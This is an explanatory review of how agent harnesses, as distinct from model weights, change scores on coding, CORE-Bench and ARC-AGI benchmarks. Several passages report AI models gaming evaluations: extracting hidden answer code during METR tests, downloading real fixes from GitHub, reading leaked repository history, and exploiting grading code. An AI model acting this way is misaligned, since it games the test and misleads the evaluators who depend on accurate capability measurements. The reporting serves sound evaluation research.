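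METR tested GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 within about six months of their release, in harnesses that existed at the time. Three of the four harnesses were variations on the same loop, in which the model acts and then sees the result. The comparison is good evidence about the gains from refining that loop, but it is less informative about a model capped for ten years, which might run in harnesses that work quite differently.

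Measuring such gains has also become harder as models have improved. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are long enough. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used a ReAct harness and reported no comparison with Codex, although OpenAI had supplied instructions for setting Codex up. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number a robust measurement. It also believes the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the harness could change the measured horizon without making the model better at the tasks.

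## Coding benchmarks run with the same model in different harnesses

METR compared harnesses on its own tasks and found little difference between the competent ones. Public coding benchmarks allow many more comparisons, because different teams have run the same models on the same tasks in their own harnesses. In some of these comparisons a model's score doubles or even rises tenfold with no change to the weights, while in others it barely changes.

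The best-known of these benchmarks is SWE-bench, from 2023. Each task comes from a real report of a bug or missing feature in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the developers dealt with it, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some of these tests fail on the original code. Others already pass and must keep passing, so a fix that breaks something else doesn't count. SWE-bench Lite is a smaller subset of the tasks, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 that human reviewers checked and OpenAI released in 2024.

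### GPT-4 and the first harnesses for SWE-bench

In the earliest set-ups, a search program chose files that seemed relevant to the bug report and put them in the prompt. The model then wrote its whole fix in one answer and could not open another file or run the code. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite this way and 28.3% in a later harness called CodeR.

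In the meantime, harness developers had changed how the model worked. SWE-agent, from 2024, gave models commands for searching a codebase, viewing and editing files, and running tests. CodeR, from the same year, also divided the work among separate copies of the model, so that one reproduced the bug, another edited the code and another checked the result. With these harnesses, GPT-4 fixed bugs that it had not fixed before. Most of the improvement probably came from letting it work as programmers normally do, since a human who saw only a few files and could never run the program would also do badly.

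Newer models can score well with a much simpler harness. The core of mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down successor to SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only one tool, a command line. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, though with much newer models than GPT-4.

### Large differences between current harnesses

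Recent benchmarks still find wide gaps. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran seven general-purpose harnesses with three models on 350 tasks from the SWE-bench family, three times each. Qwen 3.6-flash solved 62.8% of the tasks in the best harness, Hermes Agent, and 38.5% in the worst, GenericAgent, a gap of 24.3 percentage points. The gap was 10.2 points for each of the other two models. (*Doc2Harness* (2026) quotes 27.4 points for this benchmark, which seems to come from an earlier version of the paper.)

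One harness, GenericAgent, accounts for much of this. Its developers designed it to use few tokens, and it came last with all three models. Without GenericAgent and a modified version of it, the gaps shrink to 10.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, 4.4 for GLM 5.1 and 5.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Changing the model made a bigger difference. In Hermes Agent, the strongest model scored 18.9 points higher than the weakest.

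Zheng and colleagues also tested how much the score depends on the adapter, the code that connects a harness to the benchmark. With a bare adapter, GLM 5.1 had to write its correction as a patch, a strictly formatted list of lines to remove and add. It solved 19.3% of the tasks, and in 69.1% of cases the benchmark couldn't apply the patch because of errors such as a wrong line number or a missing line break. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark produced the patch from the edited files. The same model in the same harness then solved 71.2%.

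Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) went beyond software repair in *Harness-Bench*. They built 300 tasks from everyday computer work, such as updating business records or sorting submitted documents, and gave partial credit for each completed part. They ran ten models in seven harnesses on the 274 text-only tasks. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, a small open-weight model called Qwen3.8-27B, scored 39.2 points higher, with 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

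The records of the Qwen runs partly explain this. In Goose, Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that the harness does not have, while other models read the files through the command line. Once Qwen got the information it needed, it often failed to act on it. Models with higher average scores generally varied less across harnesses, which suggests that stronger models recover better from an awkward interface.

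The gap between the best and worst of seven harnesses also exaggerates what a user could gain, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once, and the highest of seven scores is usually partly due to luck. For a fairer estimate, they chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using one good harness for every model, choosing per model raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and left the average score almost unchanged.

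### The CORE-Bench rerun

One of the largest recent jumps came from a strong model on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. In the hardest version, the agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. Researchers built a harness for the benchmark, CORE-Agent, which was once the better choice. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites GPT-4o scores of 21.5% in CORE-Agent and 6.7% in AutoGPT.

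By late 2025, CORE-Agent had become the weaker harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a cost of $169 for the CORE-Agent run and $87 for the Claude Code run, so the higher score did not simply come from more computation.

The score then rose to 95% when Kapoor's team checked the answers by hand. The automatic grader had accepted only answers within a narrow range, which the team had set by running each paper's code three times. If the runs gave identical results, it rejected answers that differed by a tiny rounding error. Some questions also had more than one valid interpretation. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks and removed a ninth, whose data had disappeared from the web. These faults had gone unnoticed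 while the best agents scored around 20%, because few agents got far enough to trigger them. Kapoor gives no regraded score for CORE-Agent, so the fair comparison between the harnesses remains 42% against 78%.

Other Claude models' scores changed less. Between CORE-Agent and Claude Code, Sonnet 4 rose from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. Each figure comes from one run on about 45 tasks, so one task changes a score by more than two points. Even so, Opus 4.5 did worse in CORE-Agent than the older Opus 4.1, which suggests that the harness limited the newer model's score.

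Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. METR's comparison slightly favours the second explanation. If Opus 4.5 depended on Claude Code, it should also have done better there than in METR's plain ReAct harness, but it didn't. However, METR used different tasks, so this doesn't settle the question.

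### Comparisons that found almost no difference

Scores on these benchmarks vary between runs of the same set-up. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite ten runs of one set-up on SWE-bench Verified whose scores differed by up to 6 points. A single run in each of two harnesses therefore can't show whether a small difference comes from the harness or from chance.

Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with no internet access. They also repeated runs in the same harness, so they could compare the effect of switching harness with the variation between identical runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. Switching to a different model changed 26%.

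The other 445 tasks allowed a more precise comparison. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

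Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. On the 45 hardest tasks, its result was within one task of its results in the current release. This agrees with Ben Sghaier and colleagues' finding that 35 releases of Qwen Code brought no significant improvement. However, 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate gain. Liu and Han calculate that they would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. The easier tasks left little room for one harness to do better than another, because Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of them in every harness.

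SWE-bench tasks are also public, which makes them less useful for comparing harnesses. Models may have seen the fixes in training, and a model that remembers a fix can produce it in almost any harness. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, avoided this by using 80 private tasks, of which 61 came from codebases that Arjmandi's organisation owns and 19 were programming-contest problems that appeared after the models' documented training cutoffs. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own agent software and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, then ran both in deepagents, a harness that works with any developer's models. Each combination of model and harness had two attempts per task.

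Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a difference of −1.25 points (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents, a difference of +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9). Arjmandi stresses that these intervals are too wide to show that the harnesses are equally good.

The average for Opus 4.8 may also combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on tasks from the private codebases and 23.7 points ahead on the contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the result needs a new test. The averages also don't carry over to ordinary work, because Arjmandi included every task on which Claude and GPT had disagreed in an earlier screening. Such tasks made up 30% of the test but only 9% of the full collection.

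Time limits also mattered. With Opus 4.8, deepagents reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts, compared with one for Anthropic's harness. In 11 of those 32 attempts, the code already contained a working fix, and Arjmandi counted these as successes. Counting them as failures would have put Anthropic's harness 5 or 6 points ahead.

### Was the starting harness competent or crippled?

These results are easier to reconcile when one considers what was wrong with the weaker harness. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a model handicapped by a context window of only 20,480 tokens, about a tenth of what Yao and colleagues allowed. Having the harness shorten old tool outputs and intervene when the model got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same changes helped three other models without being adjusted for them.

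| Source | Model | Harnesses | Scores | Problem with the weaker set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* | GPT-4 | Retrieved files, CodeR | 2.7%, 28.3% | Could not open files or run code |
| Zheng and colleagues | GLM 5.1 | OpenClaw with bare and full adapter | 19.3%, 71.2% | Most patches had formatting errors |
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | Goose, OpenCode | 25.9, 65.1 | Lacked a tool the model expected |
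| Lewis | One model, fixed | Same harness, two settings | 25%, 43% | Very small context window, badly managed |
| Kapoor | Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent, Claude Code | 42%, 78% | Unknown, perhaps unsuitable instructions |
| Liu and Han | Average of four | mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code | 0.2 points apart | None known |
| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | deepagents, OpenAI's harness | 54.4%, 55.6% | Slower |

In most cases with a large gain, something specific had stopped the model from doing work it could already do. When both harnesses provide enough context and let the model read files, edit them and run code, the model's scores usually differ by a few points.

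The handicap may be obvious only afterwards, though. CORE-Agent's developers had built it for exactly these tasks, and it had beaten AutoGPT by a wide margin. Anyone who had tested Opus 4.5 only in CORE-Agent would have had no obvious reason to suspect that its score could nearly double in another harness.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the harness is what limits performance on long tasks, because the model only proposes actions, while the harness has to detect when the work has gone off course and correct it. SWE-bench's tasks are too short to really test this claim, since people could do most of even the hardest ones within four hours. The available evidence from other benchmarks suggests that the model matters more. Liu and Han cite Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer tasks, on which scores spanned 4.9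 points across five harnesses with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that newer models generally scored higher than older or smaller ones on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, so harnesses alone could not explain the results.

Some gains come from finding a harness that suits a particular model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations, using five models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. For four of the models, the best harness changed from one benchmark to another. The fifth, Kimi K3, did best in the openJiuwen harness on every benchmark, because openJiuwen caught errors that Kimi K3 was prone to make.

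The same model can also solve different tasks in different harnesses. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), the lightweight model Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one of six harnesses but only 5 in all six. Some of this difference may not come from the harnesses, because Liu and Han's reruns suggest that the model would also have solved some new tasks on a second attempt in the same harness.

### Higher scores without more ability

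A better score in a new harness does not always mean that the model completed more tasks properly, because the tests may be faulty, as in CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in 2026 after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited, as Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. The audit covered problems that models often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Fixing tests that reject correct answers raises a model's score without changing what it can do. Until they are fixed, these tests also hide real improvements.

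A harness can also give the model access to the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the internet. Zheng and colleagues found that agents could look up the real fix even without the internet, because some task environments still contained the project's later history. When the researchers removed this history, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0, and none of the eight models they tested improved. A harness with better search tools would find such leaks more often, so the cheating is easy to mistake for progress.

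Some agents attack the grading program instead of doing the task. Buntz describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to look for weaknesses in eight well-known benchmarks. It scored at or near 100% on six of them without solving any tasks. This shows that the benchmarks were vulnerable, but not that developers had earned their published scores that way. Ordinary models sometimes exploit graders unprompted, though. Buntz cites METR's finding that models exploited the scoring code in up to 100% of attempts on certain research tasks where they could see it.

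Developers can also overfit a harness to a test. Zheng and colleagues included a version of GenericAgent that a program had improved automatically, and it beat the original by 2.8 to 6.6 points. The program had used results from the same 350 tasks that the researchers then used to score the new version, so they warn against treating the gain as a fair comparison. The gain may carry over to other tasks, but only a test on held-out tasks could show how much.

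### When a larger harness makes a model worse

Adding to a harness can also make a model fail some tasks it used to solve. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoHarnessBench* with simulated business software and other computer tasks. They started with the most commonly needed tools and added rarer ones in stages, then retested the model on earlier tasks. Everything the model needed for those tasks was still available, and its weights and prompts had not changed. In separate tests, they added written procedures the model could look up, or specialist agents it could delegate work to.

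Models lost some performance on earlier tasks in all three kinds of test. The project page for Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench* gives the largest loss as 34.7% of earlier performance, with helper agents. A figure in the paper shows losses of 46.4% for helper agents, 13.8% for procedures and 12.1% for tools. The losses with helper agents are less dramatic than they sound. GPT-5 solved only about 4% of the 63 tasks behind the 34.7% figure when it had the full set of helpers, so one or two tasks more or less would change that percentage a lot.

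More tools were still better on balance. On 454 business tasks, GPT-5 solved 26.0% when it had only the tools each task needed and 30.2% when it had the whole catalogue, though it used almost three times as many tokens with the catalogue. The best method for saving lessons from earlier tasks raised this to 38.6% on tasks it had not learned from. On the other benchmark, the same method lowered the score from 12.2% to 10.1%.

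A fixed model may also not use the features of a newer harness. Ke and colleagues found that GPT-5 used almost none of the written procedures available to it, while the newer GPT-5.5, running in Codex, used 82% of them when given only those relevant to the task. An automatic method for rewriting prompts raised GPT-5's use to 31%. With the full library of procedures, the method raised GPT-5's success rate on business tasks from 18.9% to 24.1%. An older model can therefore benefit from harness features introduced after its training, but someone may first have to find a prompt that gets the model to use them.

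## Harness gains on the ARC puzzle benchmarks

Coding benchmarks may understate how much a harness can matter, because developers train their models heavily on programming and a codebase's files contain most of what a programmer needs to know. The ARC benchmarks consist of puzzles and small games that the test-taker has not seen before. Changing the harness has often moved a fixed model's score on these benchmarks by tens of percentage points.

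The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the ARC benchmark series. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

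### Programs that solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles

Without a harness, a model receives the puzzle and replies with a grid. A harness can instead have the model write a program that carries out the hidden rule. The harness runs the program on the example inputs, compares the output with the supplied answers, and shows the model any mismatch so it can correct the program. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the 2025 competition, describes such "refinement loops" as the year's defining theme.

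Symbolica, which develops the agent framework Agentica, built a harness of this kind. The harness keeps a Python session open where the model can test ideas, and lets the model start up to nine more copies of itself to work on parts of a puzzle. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) gives scores for three models on the 120 public puzzles. The table adds the share of the plain model's failures that the harness removed.

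| Model | Plain | With Agentica | Gain in points | Failures removed | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | 49.6% | 21.4 | 30% | $1.37, $10.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.8% | 70.3% | 10.5 | 26% | $2.05, $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | 85.3% | 6.3 | 30% | $3.81, $6.94 |

The stronger models gained fewer points, but they also had less room to improve. Opus 4.6 could have gained at most 21 points, which is less than Opus 4.5 gained. The harness removed about the same share of failures for all three models. The odds of success still rose most for Opus 4.5, 2.5-fold compared with 1.5-fold for Opus 4.6. Three models are too few to show whether harnesses matter less for stronger models.

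The middle row is also uncertain because GPT-5.2's score without the harness covers only 107 of the 120 puzzles. Symbolica gives 53.3% for all 120, which matches counting the other 13 as failures. If the model did fail those 13, the harness added 17 points. Extra computation probably explains some of the gain for Opus 4.5, whose cost per puzzle rose more than sevenfold.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from running code, since Opus 4.5 used an average of only 1.4 agents per attempt, counting the initial agent. Symbolica also cites a score of 68.3% by GPT-5.2 in a harness with a Python session but no extra agents.

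Opus 4.6 without a harness scored far higher than Opus 4.5 with one, at about a third of the cost. Adding Agentica to Opus 4.5 made up about two fifths of the difference between the two models without a harness. Some of that difference may come from training on similar puzzles. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation believes that developers have trained recent models on many such puzzles, deliberately or not.

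### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan routes so that ghosts hold switches open. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules introduced in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it without having played it before.

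The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people took. For a level that the model completes,

S = (h / a)²,

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. A model that needs 100 actions where people needed 10 scores 1% for the level. A level that the model doesn't finish scores zero, and a cap limits the credit for beating people. Later levels carry more weight in the score for a game, and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

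Because the score squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, a model that completes every level scores about 6% if it takes four times as many actions as people, and 25% if it takes twice as many. A harness that only cut wasted moves could therefore quadruple a low score without helping the model complete any more levels. Scores below 1% mean that a model completed very little, because official runs stop a level at about five times the human number of actions, and a level completed just within that limit still earns 4%.

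ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. Scores on the public and semi-private games are not comparable, and no simple correction converts one into the other. The public games don't cover all the mechanics of the hidden ones, and developers can study them while building a harness. The benchmark paper describes the public games as easier, and some results fit that. In ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, for example, Opus 4.8 scores 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. But ARC Prize's testing policy now describes the public games as harder, and it counts differences of up to 15 points between the two sets as good agreement.

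### Opus 4.6 on the public games

ARC Prize's original harness gave the model no tools and a prompt of five short sentences, which told it to win the game and reply with its next action. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% on the public games in a run that cost about $8,900.

On the day of the benchmark's release, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 36.1% for the same model at a cost of $1,005. In Symbolica's harness, Arcgentica, a coordinating copy of the model leaves all play to other copies, which explore, form and test theories, carry out solutions, and report back in short summaries. The model completed 113 of 182 levels, so the rise reflects many new levels as well as fewer wasted moves. Symbolica called the score unverified. Scores on individual games ranged from 0.2% to 97.6%.

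In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) later described a simpler harness from Duke University, which reached 42.4% with Opus 4.6. They also rescored Symbolica's published runs with a newer version of the scoring program, which raised Symbolica's score from 36.1% to 39.0%. The remaining difference of about three points is small given how much results vary between runs, especially as Symbolica published only one run per game. Nearly all of the known gain for Opus 4.6 on these games was therefore available on the first day.

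Fox and colleagues also ran the models in ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, without their addition. PRO-LONG beat these by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model, so Opus 4.6 must have scored between 21% and 27% in plain Claude Code. More than half of the model's rise from 0.25% came from giving it files and code in an ordinary harness that many programmers already used every day.

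### Discarded reasoning and lost history

The minimal harness also lacked things that the models need even when they aren't using tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two of them for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI trains its models to write private reasoning before each reply or tool call. In ChatGPT and Codex, that reasoning stays in the conversation, so the model can return to it later. ARC Prize's harness deleted it after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

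The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see only about 40 boards at once. In Symbolica's harness, Opus 4.6 took 118 to 516 actions on the four games where it did best. In a game that long, a model in the minimal harness would have lost the record of most of its early experiments, including those that revealed what the keys do.

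OpenAI kept the private reasoning between moves and used compaction, which summarizes the older part of the conversation instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. The model wrote only about a sixth as many tokens, so the gain did not come from more computation. It needed less reasoning before each move because it could use what it had already worked out. The post gives no score for either change alone, so their separate contributions are unknown.

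The same harness had misled people who read the models' transcripts closely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and attributed the failures to the models, which noticed the effects of actions without forming general rules, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and completed levels without learning from them. But a model that loses its reasoning after every move would be expected to fail to build on earlier discoveries. The harness can't explain every failure, since a model with perfect memory could still mistake a new game for Tetris. However, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games in that harness and averaged 41.2% on the public ones with PRO-LONG. Even allowing for the different games, much of its poor performance was caused by something other than its weights.

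### What a searchable log adds

PRO-LONG adds a text file to a coding agent. After every action, the harness appends the move, the resulting board, the level, the score and the model's stated plan to the file. It never summarises or deletes anything. The file can grow to more than 300,000 lines, far more than fits in a context window, so the model searches it with short programs. The model might look up every move that changed the score, or write a simulation of the game and replay the recorded moves to check whether it predicts the recorded boards.

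The baseline harness in these tests was already competent, with the same coding tools and a context window of about 250,000 tokens, and the model could save its own notes and boards as files. Adding the log raised scores on the public games by an average of 18.0 points across the models. Fox and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 five times in each set-up, and its average score rose from 24.0% to 41.2% with the log.

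They then took tools away from GPT-5.5 while leaving the log in place:

| Tools available with the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

A model with the log but only a file reader scored 23.1%, about the same as the 24.0% it scored with every tool but no log. With the log and every tool, it scored 41.2%. The two depend on each other because the tools let the model search the log with code, and the log helps little if the model has to read it line by line. It therefore makes little sense to credit a fixed number of points to each.

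Other tests suggest that the log did more than make up for a short context window. When Fox and colleagues had Codex summarise the conversation at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, GPT-5.5's score fell without the log but not with it. Deleting all of the model's own files after every call lowered its score by about four points without the log and by almost nothing with it. The model's notes had apparently been an incomplete substitute for the log.

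The log made a large difference in games whose rules become clear only over many moves, but little difference where the current board shows nearly everything that matters. In one maze-like game where the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log, compared with an average of 34.2% without it. Without being told to, the model wrote a simulation of the game and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. WorldModeler, a rival harness, has a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the model to build such simulations. With GPT-5.5 it scored 45.1%, only four points more than PRO-LONG, whose prompt has about 30 lines, and it used 5.8 times as many tokens, weighted by price.

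Competent harnesses rarely differ this much on software tasks, where the model can reread the files at any time. In an unfamiliar game, much of the evidence about the rules is only in the history of play. As with CORE-Agent, the handicap became obvious only afterwards.

Fox and colleagues worked on the public games, so the log might have suited only those. They therefore also tested it on NetHack, an old and very long dungeon game. They let a model play five times in a row from the same starting point and scored its best game. GPT-5.6 averaged 24.5% with a log that carried over between games and 13.5% without one, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 averaged 11.3% with it and 5.1% without. The log helped only modestly in the first game, when there was no earlier play to learn from. Results on the fully private ARC games offer some further support. The first milestone prize in ARC Prize's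 2026 competition went to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, much as in the Duke harness.

### GPT-6 Astra in two official harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

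| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

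Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard one. When Astra solved the same game in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and finished 3.7 times faster. GPT-5.6 Sol had similarly used more tokens and scored lower in the minimal harness.

In the top row, the model's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning turned off. It should have had little hidden reasoning to retain in that setting, so most of the gain presumably came from keeping more of the conversation itself and summarising it as it grew. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its thinking into its visible notes, which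 that harness preserves.

Astra's notes show that a model can partly make up for a poor harness. Astra developed a compact notation for objects, positions and planned moves. A single short line recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models use similar notation, but less precisely. Good notes may be one reason Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%.

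TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixed the effect of a new model with that of a new harness. Changing only the model added 55 points in the Standard harness, and then changing only the harness added another 37. This split depends on which change is counted first. Sol might also have scored much higher on the semi-private games with its reasoning retained, and the new model would then account for a smaller share of the total gain.

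Astra's gain also shows that better models do not always gain fewer points from a better harness. On ARC-AGI-2, the strongest of the three models started at 79% and had little room to improve. Astra started lower, at 62.7%, and the improved harness eliminated almost all of its failures.

### The dispute over a fair harness

ARC Prize originally decided to keep harness results off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure how a model handles a new kind of task, without giving it credit for the human ingenuity in a harness built for that task. To show how easily someone could inflate a public score, it released a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human solutions.

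The foundation also had evidence from harnesses built in good faith. Before the launch, it hired researchers to develop general harnesses using three public games, then tested these on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, TR87, Opus 4.6 went from 0% without a harness to 97.1% with an early version of the Duke harness. On another, BP35, it stayed at 0%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the model could evidently read the boards and the message format well enough to win, and that harness gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

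The first conclusion is well supported. The second goes further than the example allows, because the harness worked almost perfectly on TR87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. It failed completely on BP35, so the gain was unreliable on new games but did not disappear. Models using this type of harness can also make progress on BP35. Fox and colleagues later ran Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, with PRO-LONG and a limit of 2,000 actions per game. Taking the better of up to two runs on each game, it averaged 97.4%. An average that high over 25 games is possible only if the model scored at least about a third on BP35. The improvement over Opus 4.6 on that game came from a better model, a better harness or both.

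OpenAI objected to the minimal harness for a different reason. It argued that every test includes choices about settings and prompts, so a harness that deletes reasoning does not measure the model by itself. The minimal harness removed features that the model had relied on throughout its training and that any customer could turn on. OpenAI recommends comparing models using settings that match its own products.

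Both sides had a reasonable point, and their positions ended up fairly close. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings open to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledges that models from different developers would then run under different conditions. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, clearly labelled. However, The Decoder's headline again compares scores from different test sets, since Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones.

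PRO-LONG is harder to classify under Chollet's rule. A complete, searchable log is a general idea that also worked on NetHack. But the prompt for the ARC games describes their format, mentions that most have a step limit and suggests looking for connected shapes on the board. When ARC Prize ran Astra with PRO-LONG, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols in a single maze game. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had neither a computer to program nor paper for notes.

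Using the same minimal interface for every model is useful for ranking them, but deciding whether a model is safe to keep in use requires knowing what it can do in the best harness people are likely to build. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score would have been a poor guide to how well it could learn an unfamiliar game.

The highest claims for older models deserve more caution. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level in the company's harness, which adopts PRO-LONG's log. The result covers only the public games, and nobody independent has verified it, though Fable 5's average of 94.6% on the public games in PRO-LONG makes it more plausible. The company compares its result with Opus 5's official score of 30.16%, but that score came from the semi-private games, so the comparison doesn't show that the harness added 70 points. The result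 also doesn't indicate how Opus 5 would do in the same harness on games the developers had never seen. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports work on the same benchmark with a harness that the model improves as it plays.

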